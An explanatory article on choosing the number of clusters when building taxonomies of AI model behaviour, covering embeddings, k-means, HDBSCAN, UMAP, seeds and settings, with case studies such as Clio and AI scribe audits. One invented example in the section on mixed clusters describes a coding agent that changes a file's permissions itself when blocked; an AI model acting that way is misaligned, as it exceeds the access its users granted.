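# Choosing the Number of Clusters in Taxonomies of AI Model Behaviour

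## How clustering turns model outputs into a list of behaviours

A taxonomy of AI model behaviour is a set of named and defined categories for what a model does, such as inventing a citation or asking permission before deleting a file. Companies and researchers build these taxonomies to learn how people use a model, where it goes wrong and which faults recur. One person can sort a few hundred outputs by hand. For a million conversations, or for the logs of an agent (a model that works through a task step by step with software tools), analysts do most of the sorting with cluster analysis, a family of statistical methods that group similar items without a prepared list of categories.

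An embedding model first turns each text into an embedding, a vector of numbers, so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. A clustering algorithm then puts nearby vectors into groups, or clusters, and a language model reads some members of each cluster and writes a name for it. The output looks like a list of behaviours, but its length depends on settings the analyst chose, which fix how finely the algorithm divides the items. A list of 25 ways a model fails might have had 12 or 60 entries under other settings, though readers can easily mistake the number for a finding about the model. A cluster also may not match a behaviour, which is something a model does that a person can define in words and then recognise in new outputs without seeing the cluster.

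### From transcripts to named clusters

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to study what people do with its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three outside groups have since used it, each on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The system's early stages follow the usual pipeline closely.

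The analyst first chooses the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one item to be clustered. Clio clusters whole conversations. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report on a tool for monitoring agents, clusters single steps, each of which is one message, tool call or tool result. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) clusters test questions that a model got wrong. The choice of unit can change which clusters appear. If an agent sends the same failed request forty times in one run, clustering by run treats all of them as part of one item, while clustering by step produces forty almost identical items, which may be enough to form their own cluster.

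Many pipelines then have a language model describe each item, and cluster the descriptions instead of the raw text. Clio uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, to answer a fixed question about every conversation. Tamkin and colleagues call the attribute this extracts a facet. One such question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer may be at most two sentences long and must leave out names. In an example from WildChat, a public collection of chat transcripts, a user asked in broken English how to keep a fine-tuning run from using too much of the graphics processor (GPU). The summary describes a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model. It omits whether the advice worked, so later stages can't group conversations by that.

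The question therefore determines which items count as alike. As Tamkin and colleagues point out, a question about topic and a question about prompting style group different conversations together. A question about the user's request yields a taxonomy of what people want. To get a taxonomy of what the model does, the analyst has to ask about the model's conduct, for example whether the assistant pushed back on the user at any point. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty with failures. Embeddings of the test question alone tend to group failures by subject, even when the kinds of error differ. They therefore had GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer departed from the correct one, and embedded that description together with the question, so that similarity depends on the error as well as the subject.

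The model that writes the descriptions also introduces errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when a question demands a judgment about every conversation, Claude will supply one whether or not the conversation supports it. If asked to criticise a conversation in which Claude behaved properly, the model will still produce a criticism. These criticisms then form clusters of faults, and the taxonomy overstates how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing an explicit "nothing notable" answer or applying a separate filter before clustering. In the pilot, it withheld one facet from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading cluster descriptions. Dar avoids the problem by embedding the agents' steps directly, which also takes little enough compute to do for every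 step. He acknowledges that long blocks of code inside a step can obscure the features an analyst cares about.

The next step is to turn each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers. Clio uses a model called all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers per summary. Analysts commonly compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of why pairs of language models fail at tasks that one model can solve alone, instead used TF-IDF to represent 700 descriptions of failed dialogues. This method gives each word or two-word phrase a weight that rises with its frequency in the description and falls with the number of descriptions that contain it. Texts that share distinctive vocabulary end up close together, so two descriptions of the same mistake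 in different words can be far apart. *FailureScope* (2026) represents each task mainly by which of 18 models failed it, with a small contribution from the task's wording.

Some pipelines shorten the vectors before clustering them. Distances in hundreds of dimensions tend to become alike, which makes dense and sparse regions harder to tell apart. UMAP, a common tool for shortening vectors, replaces each one with a few coordinates while keeping items near their original neighbours as far as possible. The step is optional. Clio forms its clusters without it and uses UMAP only to draw a two-dimensional map for people to browse. Separate patches of points on such a map are weak evidence of separate groups, because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods far better than the gaps between them.

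Clio then clusters the full 768-number vectors with k-means, an algorithm that returns as many clusters as the analyst requests. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster after reading 50 summaries drawn at random from it and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its centre. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that should distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The GPU question ended up in "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". Clio calls these groups base clusters and later arranges them in a hierarchy.

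Cluster names shape what a reader believes the clusters contain. In the simplest version of Dar's tool, a language model names each cluster from a small sample near its centre and never sees the other clusters, so two clusters with the same content can receive different names by accident. Clio addresses this with contrasting examples, but a model told to state a difference will probably state one even where the two groups hardly differ. Sun and colleagues banned generic words such as "verify", "communicate" and "collaborate" from their names because they feared that the naming model would otherwise give quite different failures the same vague label. The ban makes the names more specific, but it cannot make the clusters themselves more specific. In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic advises researchers to read cluster names and descriptions as interpretations, not as an objective measure of what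 the conversations contain.

### How three algorithms form groups

In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which sets the resolution, meaning how finely the items are divided. The algorithm places k provisional centres among the embeddings, often at random. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the items assigned to it (the centroid), and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between the items and their centroids or leaves it unchanged. Poorly placed starting centres can lead to a poor clustering, so analysts usually run the algorithm several times and keep the best result.

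Agglomerative clustering starts with each item in its own cluster. The algorithm merges the two closest clusters, and repeats this until no two clusters are closer than a distance threshold. The distance between two clusters is commonly measured as the average distance between the members of one and the members of the other. With this rule and cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, a threshold of 0.2 keeps two clusters apart when the average similarity between their members is below 0.8. The analyst doesn't choose the number of clusters directly, but the threshold determines how fine the clusters are and, for any given set of embeddings, how many there are.

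HDBSCAN builds clusters from dense regions. For each item, it measures the distance to a chosen neighbour, such as the fifth-nearest, which is short in a crowded region and long in an empty one. It then treats any two items as at least as far apart as the larger of their two neighbour distances, which moves isolated items further from the rest. In effect, it links every pair of items closer than some limit and gradually lowers the limit, so that the linked items split into smaller groups. If a group smaller than the minimum cluster size splits off, its items drop out. If a split leaves two groups that both reach the minimum, they become candidate clusters. HDBSCAN normally keeps the candidates that stay intact over the widest range of limits and labels the items outside them as noise. How fine-grained the clusters are depends mainly on the minimum cluster size, but also on which neighbour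 is used to measure distance.

We can show the difference with seven items, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 19, using the ordinary distance between them.

| Algorithm | Setting | Clusters returned | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | k = 2 | {1, 2, 3} {10, 11, 12, 19} | 2 |
| k-means | k = 4 | {1, 2} {3} {10, 11, 12} {19}, or an equally good split | 4 |
| Agglomerative, average distance | threshold 5 | {1, 2, 3} {10, 11, 12} {19} | 3 |
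| Agglomerative, average distance | threshold 1.2 | {1, 2} {3} {10, 11} {12} {19} | 5 |
| HDBSCAN | minimum size 3 | {1, 2, 3} {10, 11, 12}, with 19 as noise | 2 |

All of these results come from algorithms working as designed. K-means and HDBSCAN both return two clusters in the table, but K-means assigns 19 to one of them and HDBSCAN leaves it unassigned.

### Items that fit nowhere

Large collections of model outputs contain many items like the 19, and k-means cannot set them aside. Dar's tool assigns every embedded step to its nearest centroid, however far away it is. Sun and colleagues began with 700 descriptions, and the sixteen cluster sizes they report add up to 700, so each oddity among the descriptions counts as an instance of one of the sixteen themes. This makes the clusters look complete, but their edges fill up with items that have little to do with the clusters' names.

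Clustering with a distance threshold leaves unusual items in clusters of one or two, and the analyst has to decide whether to count a pattern seen only once. HDBSCAN instead treats groups below its minimum cluster size as noise. Any count from a method that sets items aside needs to be reported with the share of noise, because 25 clusters might cover nearly all the data or only half of it. *FailureScope* reports 25 clusters with 3.0% noise, or about 38 of 1,253 tasks.

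Items can also disappear after the algorithm has finished. For privacy, Anthropic drops every cluster that falls below a minimum number of conversations or accounts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a review stage at which a language model leaves small clusters out of the taxonomy if they are mixed, vague or too small to support a label. Both rules are sensible for an overview but much less suited to a search for rare and serious conduct. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

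### Three claims that a count can make

The sentence "we found k clusters" can carry three claims of very different strength:

(a) the algorithm returned k groups;

(b) the embeddings form k separated groups, with comparatively empty space between them;

(c) the model shows k behaviours that differ in definition, cause or consequence.

Only (a) follows from running the algorithm. K-means with k = 50 will normally return 50 clusters even when the embeddings are scattered evenly in every direction and contain no groups. Clio's cluster counts are also set by its researchers, so they don't show how many natural groups the data contains. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset, and it can reach many thousands. They keep the exact values secret because these would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice as a cluster. Their cost estimate assumes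 100 conversations per cluster, which gives 1,000 base clusters for a sample of 100,000 conversations. They do not claim that the groups are separate. They describe the data as "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", a spread without natural breaks, and value k-means for marking out neighbourhoods in it.

Evidence that clusters are separate groups has to come from the distances between items, and one common measure is the silhouette. For each item, *a* is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means that the item sits well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means that it fits the neighbouring cluster almost as well. *FailureScope* reports an average of 0.119 for its 25 clusters, together with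 a permutation test meant to show that the figure reflects a real pattern in which models fail together. Even if the test succeeds, it shows only that there is structure beyond chance, not that there are 25 distinct groups, and an average of 0.119 suggests that the clusters overlap. The count of 25 also depends on a judgment to split one cluster, which held 278 of the 1,253 tasks, in two.

Even well-separated groups may not correspond to separate behaviours. Huang and colleagues define a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with a common error mechanism or underlying cause, and they warn that a dense region in the embeddings may mix several mechanisms or reflect a spurious correlation. One mechanism can also appear in several dense regions because it occurs in several kinds of task. The sixteen themes of Sun and colleagues may split mechanisms in this way. They chose k = 16 as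 the smallest number at which every cluster had one dominant task family (spatial puzzles, relational queries or constraint problems). Under that rule, a mistake that agents make equally often in all three families has to appear in at least three clusters, because a single cluster containing every case would have no dominant family.

After naming the sixteen clusters, Sun and colleagues regrouped them into four stages at which a conversation goes wrong: making claims, asking the partner, combining the two partners' information, and rechecking the answer. The same 700 descriptions therefore support a count of sixteen and a count of four. One cluster is named "failed_to_confirm_wall_layout" and another "moved_without_confirming_layout". The first belongs to the asking stage and the second to the combining stage, although the names could pass for two wordings of one fault. Whether they are one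 behaviour or two depends on how someone defines the fault, which can't be determined from distances between vectors. For the four stages, the team did write definitions, and had a separate language model apply them to every dialogue without access to the cluster labels. The four stages therefore have a better claim to be behaviours than the sixteen clusters do.

### Near-duplicate clusters and mixed clusters

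A list of clusters can differ from a list of behaviours in two ways. One is near-duplicate clusters, where two or more clusters hold the same behaviour under different wording or names. Suppose that clustering a coding agent's logs produces one cluster called "Re-runs failing Python tests" and another called "Repeats the JavaScript build after an error". In both, the agent runs a command, reads the error message, changes nothing and runs the command again. Most of the words in the logs differ because the programming languages differ, so the embeddings are far apart. An engineer who wanted to stop the agent from retrying blindly would find the same problem listed twice.

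A mixed cluster is one cluster that holds several behaviours. In the same invented logs, a cluster called "Handles permission errors" contains 200 steps in which the agent lacks permission to open a file. In 150 of them it stops and asks the user, and in the other 50 it changes the file's permissions itself and carries on. The steps lie close together because the error message takes up most of the text in each one. The name is accurate for all 200 steps, but it doesn't distinguish asking the user from changing the permissions, which a safety reviewer would want to know.

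Both errors occur in working systems. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of Clio's clusters may describe the same behaviour, and they also list overly broad labels on diverse clusters as a limitation. Dar has a coding agent check whether each proposed cluster is a "grab-bag" and whether one theme has been split in two. The agent reads samples from the edge of the cluster as well as the centre, because the centre of a mixed cluster often looks coherent.

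Near-duplicate clusters raise the count and mixed clusters lower it, so a plausible total doesn't show that the clusters are right. For example, if ten clusters in a list of 50 repeat others, and ten of the remaining forty hold two behaviours each, the true number of behaviours is also 50. The total is right only because the errors cancel out, and an engineer who works down the list will do some jobs twice and miss others entirely.

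### Why people care about the number

Readers treat the number of clusters as a measure of how varied a model's failures are. One objective that Huang and colleagues consider for their search for weaknesses is similar. It adds up the number of failures in each discovered failure mode, up to a cap per mode, and is meant to reward finding many modes as well as many failures in each. They say this objective is hard to optimise directly and use it only to guide the design, but it shows how a score can depend on the clustering. With a cap of 10, thirty examples of one failure score 10 if they are in one cluster, but 30 if the algorithm splits them into three near-duplicate clusters of ten. The search then appears three times as productive although it has found nothing more.

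The number of clusters can also change what people think they should do about a model. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that many language models, when told to write a metaphor involving time, give answers that fall into just two clusters. If every possible answer fell into those two, only a change to the models themselves could add a third image for time. The reanalysis applied three clustering methods to 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, and all three found more than two clusters at essentially every setting. In this reanalysis, one image dominates but many rarer ones also appear in the models' ordinary output, so a different prompt might make them more common. The rarer images are weaker evidence of variety because they come largely from five models that answer with a list of options.

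## What makes the number of clusters go up or down

Suppose eight items lie at 0, 1, 3, 4, 10, 11, 13 and 14 on a line, and neighbours are joined if the gap between them is at most some threshold. The gaps are 1, 2, 1, 6, 1, 2 and 1, so the number of clusters changes only when the threshold reaches 1, 2 or 6.

| Threshold | Clusters | Count |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | every item alone | 8 |
| from 1 up to 2 | {0, 1} {3, 4} {10, 11} {13, 14} | 4 |
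| from 2 up to 6 | {0, 1, 3, 4} {10, 11, 13, 14} | 2 |
| 6 or more | all items together | 1 |

The items are the same in every row. Between the extremes, two clusters hold over the widest range of thresholds, which is a reason to prefer two, but an analyst who has to tell 0 and 1 apart from 3 and 4 needs four. No threshold gives three clusters, because the two gaps of 2 close at the same threshold.

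Besides setting a threshold, an analyst building a taxonomy of model outputs decides what counts as an item and in what respect items should be alike. The analyst also chooses an embedding model, a clustering algorithm, a random seed and perhaps a method for reducing the number of dimensions in the vectors. Changing any of these choices can change the number of clusters, even when the model under study stays the same.

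### What counts as one item

Suppose 13 and 14 are two reports of one event, and the analyst replaces them with a single item at 13.5. The gap after 11 grows from 2 to 2.5, so a threshold of 2 now gives three clusters instead of two. In real data, removing duplicates can just as easily remove a cluster, especially if the algorithm requires a minimum number of items per cluster.

A study of medical software shows how much depends on this choice. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined three commercial AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note from a consultation. They ran 142 consultations through the products and obtained 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 then searched every note in twelve passes, eleven of which each looked for one known kind of error. It flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies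 tried to refute each remaining candidate, a third model settled disagreements, and 618 findings survived.

Several passes could report the same error, so there are fewer distinct errors than the 618 findings. A language model grouped findings that a single correction to the note would resolve, which gave about 265 distinct errors. The team checked 24 of the 167 groups with more than one finding and found none of them wrong. Grouping the findings within each note by embedding similarity instead gave 352 errors at a cosine threshold of 0.80 and 529 at 0.90. Counting the notes with at least one surviving finding gives 177.

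Fox and colleagues clustered the 618 findings, so repeated reports of one error helped a cluster reach the minimum size of ten. In one cluster, a doctor proposes a thumb splint and immediately withdraws the suggestion, but the note records the splint as fitted. This cluster holds 11 findings, all from a single consultation, that amount to about two distinct errors. It would have disappeared if the team had clustered distinct errors with the same minimum. Another cluster, on relatives mixed up in the family history, holds 18 findings from one consultation. The team advises readers to check how many consultations a cluster draws on before looking at its size.

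The standard for admitting items can also affect the number of clusters, because a larger collection can by itself yield more of them. On a sample of 1,295 candidates, one model accepted 9.3% when told to refute whatever could be refuted, and 79.0% when asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected. The more lenient review would have left several times as many items to cluster.

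For metaphors about time, the number of clusters also depends on whether replies that list several metaphors are included. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used a language model to label what time is compared to in 750 replies from 15 recent models, and found 37 different images. Leaving out the 132 replies that list several metaphors, and counting only those that give a single one, reduces the number to 11.

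### What counts as alike

An analyst can state a grouping criterion in words, but an embedding may reflect other features of the text. Fox and colleagues wanted to group the scribes' errors by how the note went wrong, not by medical subject, so they began every description with the same short phrase introducing a failure mode before embedding it.

The clusters still largely follow medical subjects. The biggest, with 111 findings, is about allergies and medication. Of these, 20 came from the pass that looked for invented material, 18 from the pass for omissions and 9 from the pass for wrong doses. One note halves a dose of paracetamol, and another records an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer is inaudible on the recording. The team had planned to place a cluster in its scheme automatically if at least 60% of the cluster's members had the same category from the pass that found them.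 No cluster reached 60%, and the median was 30%.

Grouping the same material by a different criterion gives a different count. The study also sorts its findings into four classes from earlier audits: omissions, additions, wrong content, and irrelevant or misplaced text. These classes cover all but 41 of the 618 findings, whereas the clustering produced 17 groups. Neither count is a correction of the other, because a dropped allergy and a dropped diagnosis are both omissions in the four-class scheme but fall into separate groups in the clustering.

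Theory suggests that clusters of embeddings will mainly reflect subject matter. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) models each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities for words. It shows that if a document's embedding is the average of its word embeddings, documents with different mixtures get different embeddings, and a cluster is a set of documents with similar mixtures. Two log entries about a missing file permission have nearly the same mixture even if the agent asks the user in one and overrides the permission in the other. The proof covers averages of word embeddings, but newer embedding models read words in context and may pick up more of the difference. The result therefore explains the tendency but not how strong it is in those models.

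### The embedding model

With k-means, the analyst sets the number of clusters, so the embedding model affects only which items are grouped together. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) compared text-clustering methods on human-labelled collections, including 4,156 question titles from 121 Stack Exchange forums. It ran k-means on these titles with k = 121, using two embedding models. Agreement with the forums on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.16 with all-mpnet-base-v2, the small model that Clio also uses, and 0.34 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings* (Petukhova, Matos-Carvalho and Fachada, 2024) tested five kinds of embedding with five algorithms and set k to the number of human categories each time, so its results also concern which items are grouped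 together, not how many clusters there are.

With a distance threshold, by contrast, the number of clusters can change when the scale of the distances changes. Suppose a second embedding model places the eight items at 0, 2, 6, 8, 20, 22, 26 and 28, which doubles every distance. A threshold of 2 now gives four clusters instead of two. Similarly, a cosine threshold of 0.8 tuned on one embedding model may be far too strict or too loose for another. HDBSCAN would return the same clusters if every distance doubled, because it compares crowded regions with empty ones. However, real embedding models differ in which texts they place close together as well as in scale.

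There is little direct evidence on how much the number of clusters changes between embedding models. The metaphor reanalysis used one embedding model from OpenAI and one from Google, and reports consistent results from both. This supports its claim that the replies form more than two clusters, but doesn't show that two embedding models would agree on a specific number, such as 42.

### Shortening the vectors

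Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most and discards the others. This can only shorten the distances between items, so groups that differ mainly in a discarded direction overlap. The original claim of two clusters of time metaphors came with a two-dimensional PCA plot. In the reanalysis's own data, which cover twelve topics, two directions capture only 25–41% of the variation, and capturing 90% takes 60–110.

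The two-dimensional plot can't fully explain the count of two, because the reanalysis's own two-dimensional plot for "time" shows roughly six clusters. The two plots use different models' replies, which may account for part of the difference.

Keeping more coordinates can change the number of clusters very little. When the reanalysis fitted one kind of statistical model to the original models' replies about time, the best fit had 42 clusters with 128 coordinates and 44 with 256. On its newer replies, which covered twelve topics, the number of clusters per topic ranged from 22 to 41 with 128 coordinates and from 20 to 52 with 256.

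UMAP can bring items together, as PCA does, but it can also open gaps between them. It first links each item to its near neighbours, then places the items in a few dimensions, pulling linked items together and pushing others apart. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *ibUMAP*, citing earlier work, that changing the balance between pulling and pushing makes the layout look more continuous or more clustered. Some of the gaps that HDBSCAN finds after UMAP may therefore come from the layout rather than the original data.

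UMAP can still help recover categories people recognise. In the *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024), shortening the vectors with UMAP raised agreement with human categories by about 13–15% on average for a variant of k-means and for agglomerative clustering. PCA gave the worst results. These scores don't show whether UMAP makes an algorithm return more clusters or fewer.

### The algorithm

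The meaning of a threshold depends on the algorithm. At a threshold of 2.5, joining neighbours divides the eight items into two clusters, while agglomerative clustering by average distance gives four. The average distance between {0, 1} and {3, 4} is 3, which is above the threshold, so the second method keeps them separate.

HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 2 can return either two or four clusters. If it measures local density by the distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, it finds two groups of four, each of which splits into two pairs. To choose between a group and its parts, it scores each candidate by adding up how long each item stays in it, measured on the scale of 1 divided by the distance limit. A group of four lasts from a limit of 6 down to 2 and scores 4 × (1/2 − 1/6), or about 1.33. Its two pairs last from 2 down to 1 and together score 4 × (1 − 1/2) = 2. HDBSCAN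 therefore keeps the pairs and returns four clusters, even though the groups of four last over a wider range of the distance limit itself. If it uses the distance to the second-nearest neighbour instead, items 0, 4, 10 and 14 have low local density and drop out of their groups one by one, so the groups of four never split into pairs and HDBSCAN returns two clusters.

The disagreement is larger on real text. For the 2,150 time metaphors, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* gives these counts:

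| Method | How it finds groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 or 256 coordinates | fits round clumps to the directions of the embeddings and penalises extra clumps | 42 or 44 |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 15 | looks for dense regions | 5, with 10.7% noise |
| Spectral method, 20 neighbours | links each reply to its neighbours and looks for weakly connected parts | 4 |

These methods define a cluster differently. HDBSCAN can treat one large, irregular cloud of replies as a single dense region, while a mixture model may need many round clusters to cover it. That probably happened here, since 90.2% of the replies compare time to a river. Many of the 42 clusters must then divide up replies that share an image, perhaps by phrasing or length. Someone counting images would have to merge these clusters, though they might be worth keeping for a study of style. For these replies, the choice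 of algorithm affected the number of clusters far more (4 versus 44) than doubling the number of coordinates did (42 versus 44).

### Resolution settings

BERTopic is a widely used pipeline that runs sentence embeddings through UMAP and HDBSCAN and then lists typical words for each cluster. If the user requests a number of topics, BERTopic merges clusters when HDBSCAN has found more than that number, but it doesn't split them when HDBSCAN has found fewer. When Löwe and Silcock requested 121 clusters of Stack Exchange titles, they got 70, the same number as without a request.

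*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) clustered about 270,900 Reddit documents on AI in education and got the same six clusters from requests for 10, 11, 13, 14 and 15 topics. Every run used a minimum cluster size of 541, and no request above six could have changed a result of six. The matching results therefore don't confirm that HDBSCAN had found one stable solution, as the study says they do. To learn whether six reflects the documents, the study would have had to vary the minimum size.

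A small minimum can have the opposite effect. With a minimum of 10, BERTopic found 429 clusters in another collection that Löwe and Silcock used, which contained 45,446 Reddit comments. That is about seventy times as many clusters from a sixth as many documents, although the texts also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

The rule for selecting clusters also affects how many there are. *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (2025) keeps BERTopic's defaults except for this rule and the minimum size, because both notably affect the result. Depending on the rule, HDBSCAN either keeps the longest-lasting groups or always takes the smallest ones at the ends of its tree. Taking the smallest can never give fewer clusters and often gives more.

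Analysts often choose such settings partly by looking at the number of clusters they produce. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) describes a search for settings that left few outliers and gave a "reasonable" number of topics. This is a legitimate way to make a readable summary, but the final number partly reflects what the analysts thought reasonable. Analysts may still have to choose when they use a numerical score for how well the clusters fit. In *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026), two combinations of UMAP and HDBSCAN settings had similar average scores over six random seeds (0.310 and 0.326, where 1 is perfect), but averaged 108 and 75 clusters respectively.

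### Random seeds

Some algorithms make random choices, and a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers they use. If k-means divides the eight items into three clusters, it can keep {0, 1, 3, 4} whole and split the other four into pairs, or split {0, 1, 3, 4} into pairs and keep the other four whole. Both results have the same sum of squared distances, 11, so the starting centres determine which one appears. The number of clusters stays at three, but every item is grouped differently in the two results. Freyaldenhoven notes that well-separated groups don't guarantee a unique answer for k-means in general.

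The random seed can also change the number of clusters in pipelines like BERTopic. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) says that rerunning BERTopic with the same parameters may give different results, and names UMAP and HDBSCAN as the sources. But HDBSCAN draws no random numbers, so UMAP is the more likely source. To save time, UMAP pushes each item away from a random sample of the others rather than from all of them. It also moves items immediately after each push or pull, so the order of these steps affects the result. Chen and colleagues found that in one workflow this variation changed which cluster HDBSCAN assigned items to.

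Their alternative, ibUMAP, calculates all the pushes and pulls between points before moving any of them. Its layouts vary less between runs but preserve neighbourhoods slightly less well. Fixing the seed is simpler and makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make the resulting count more typical than one from another seed.

### Seventeen kinds of scribe error, or more

Fox and colleagues tested both seeds and settings in the scribe study. They embedded the 618 descriptions with a model from Cohere, reduced the vectors to 15 dimensions with UMAP, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. They then repeated the process with three UMAP seeds, changing nothing else. The seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, so the count varied by up to four. Agreement between pairs of runs, measured by ARI, was 0.667, 0.707 and 0.808, so the groupings were similar but not the same.

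Next they varied three settings: the number of neighbours in UMAP (10 or 15), the minimum cluster size (5, 6, 8 or 10), and which nearest neighbour HDBSCAN uses to measure density (first, second or third). The 24 combinations gave 17 to 54 clusters and left 33 to 119 findings unassigned.

Before reading any of the clusters, the team wrote down that a good result would have 6 to 16 clusters, with none holding more than 45% of the findings. None of the 24 combinations of settings met this standard. The team kept the closest one, which was also the coarsest. It used 15 neighbours, a minimum size of 10 and a crowding setting of 3, and it produced 17 clusters with 55 findings unassigned. Setting the standard in advance kept the team from picking the version with the most appealing clusters, but the range of 6 to 16 was still a judgment about how long a useful list should be.

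The 111 findings in the cluster on allergies and medication all stay together only in the combination of settings the team kept. In the other 23 combinations, they split into smaller clusters. According to Fox and colleagues, finer settings split the same material without reorganising it, which makes the 17 clusters easier to defend as one level of detail among several.

They are also unusually careful in how they report the count. In the main text, they report that the 17 subcategories cover 563 of the 618 findings, that other seeds give 17 to 21 groups, and that other settings give 17 to 54. In a table caption, they repeat the results for each seed and describe the count as stable only to within a few. In the appendix, they ask anyone who uses the clusters to report the measured instability with them.

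Seventeen is the lowest count in both tests, and it comes from a corner of the grid. The team tried no minimum size above ten, and a larger one might well have given fewer clusters. "Stable to within a few" fairly describes the results across the three seeds, but the count more than tripled across the settings.

Of the 55 unassigned findings, 37 rank as critical on a written scale of clinical importance, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or safety. A reader who took the 17 clusters as the complete list of errors would miss them.

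### Seven collections with human labels

Löwe and Silcock give the widest comparison of counts, across seven public collections of texts that people have already labelled by category. The four methods below are BERTopic and three that use language models to build the categories. TopicGPT has a language model read texts one at a time and add a category when none on its list fits. A method by Chen Huang and Guoxiu He has a model label texts in batches of fifteen and then merges the labels in a single call. Löwe and Silcock's method uses several language-model agents to propose, merge and check categories.

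The table shows the number of human categories and the number of clusters each method returned when it did not have to produce an exact count.

| Collection | Human labels | BERTopic | TopicGPT | Huang and He | Löwe and Silcock, with range | Löwe and Silcock, no range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (bank queries) | 77 | 90 | 5 | 131 | 83 | 72 |
| CLINC150 (assistant queries) | 150 | 166 | 14 | 766 | 151 | 177 |
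| MASSIVE, by intent | 60 | 67 | 15 | 172 | 64 | 57 |
| MASSIVE, by domain | 18 | 67 | 12 | 476 | 20 | 16 |
| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 27 | 429 | 27 | 207 | 25 | 22 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 20 | 272 | 18 | 377 | 22 | 18 |
| Stack Exchange (question titles) | 121 | 70 | 30 | 2,764 | 117 | 35 |

The two MASSIVE rows are the best test because they contain the same 2,974 requests to a voice assistant. People have labelled these requests once by intent, with 60 categories, and once by domain, with 18. For example, asking about traffic and asking for directions are separate intents, but both belong to the transport domain. A method given only the requests has no information about which set of labels will be used to score it.

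BERTopic returned 67 clusters both times. That is close to the number of intents but nearly four times the number of domains, so its apparent accuracy depends on which labels it is compared with. TopicGPT returned 15 and 12. Huang and He's method returned 172 for the intents and 476 for the domains, which are the coarser set of human labels. TopicGPT and Huang and He's method each received the same requests and the same prompt both times, so the differences are presumably variation between runs, which Löwe and Silcock did not measure for the methods they compared with their own.

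Their own method returned 64 clusters for the intents and 20 for the domains when it had a target range. That range came from the true labels and extended 20% either side of the correct numbers, 60 and 18, giving roughly 48 to 72 for the intents and 14 to 22 for the domains. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can discover a suitable number.

Without the range, the method returned 57 and 16 clusters, which is much stronger evidence. It still received a description of the grouping criterion in these runs, such as intent or domain. The result suggests that the stated criterion can move the count from the fifties to the teens when the texts stay the same. BERTopic received no such description, so it was doing a different task when it failed to adjust.

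Two points weaken the evidence somewhat. First, the language model might remember how many categories these datasets have, since they are well-known public benchmarks. The prompt evidently named the dataset in the main runs with a range, because the researchers say they removed the name, along with the description, for a later test. Second, the counts without a range come from single runs. With a range, three runs averaged 62 clusters for the intents and 20 for the domains, with standard deviations of 3 and 2. For Stack Exchange, the standard deviation was 20 clusters, even though the range allowed only about 97 to 145.

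Stack Exchange also shows that a criterion may not be enough. The collection covers 121 forums, but when Löwe and Silcock removed the range, their method's count fell from 117 to 35. Questions about three blockchain platforms come from separate forums, but fewer than half of the titles from the two smallest of these forums name their platform, so a reader who saw only the titles could reasonably group them together. The number 121 reflects how the website divides its forums more than what the titles contain.

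Even settings that seem unrelated to resolution can change the number of clusters. Löwe and Silcock varied how many agents drafted categories before another agent merged the drafts, and added up how far the resulting counts were from the human ones across all seven collections. The total error was 50 clusters with two or three drafting agents, 21 with six or seven, and 58 with eight or nine. Each figure comes from one run per collection, so the best number of agents is uncertain.

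### What human labels can settle

Human labels can show whether a method recovers a level of detail that people have already chosen, and whether it adjusts when they choose another, but not whether the chosen level is right. For example, the news collection MN-DS, which Petukhova and colleagues used, sorts the same 10,917 articles into 17 categories at one level and 109 at the next. Neither 17 nor 109 clusters is the more correct result unless somebody has said which level they want.

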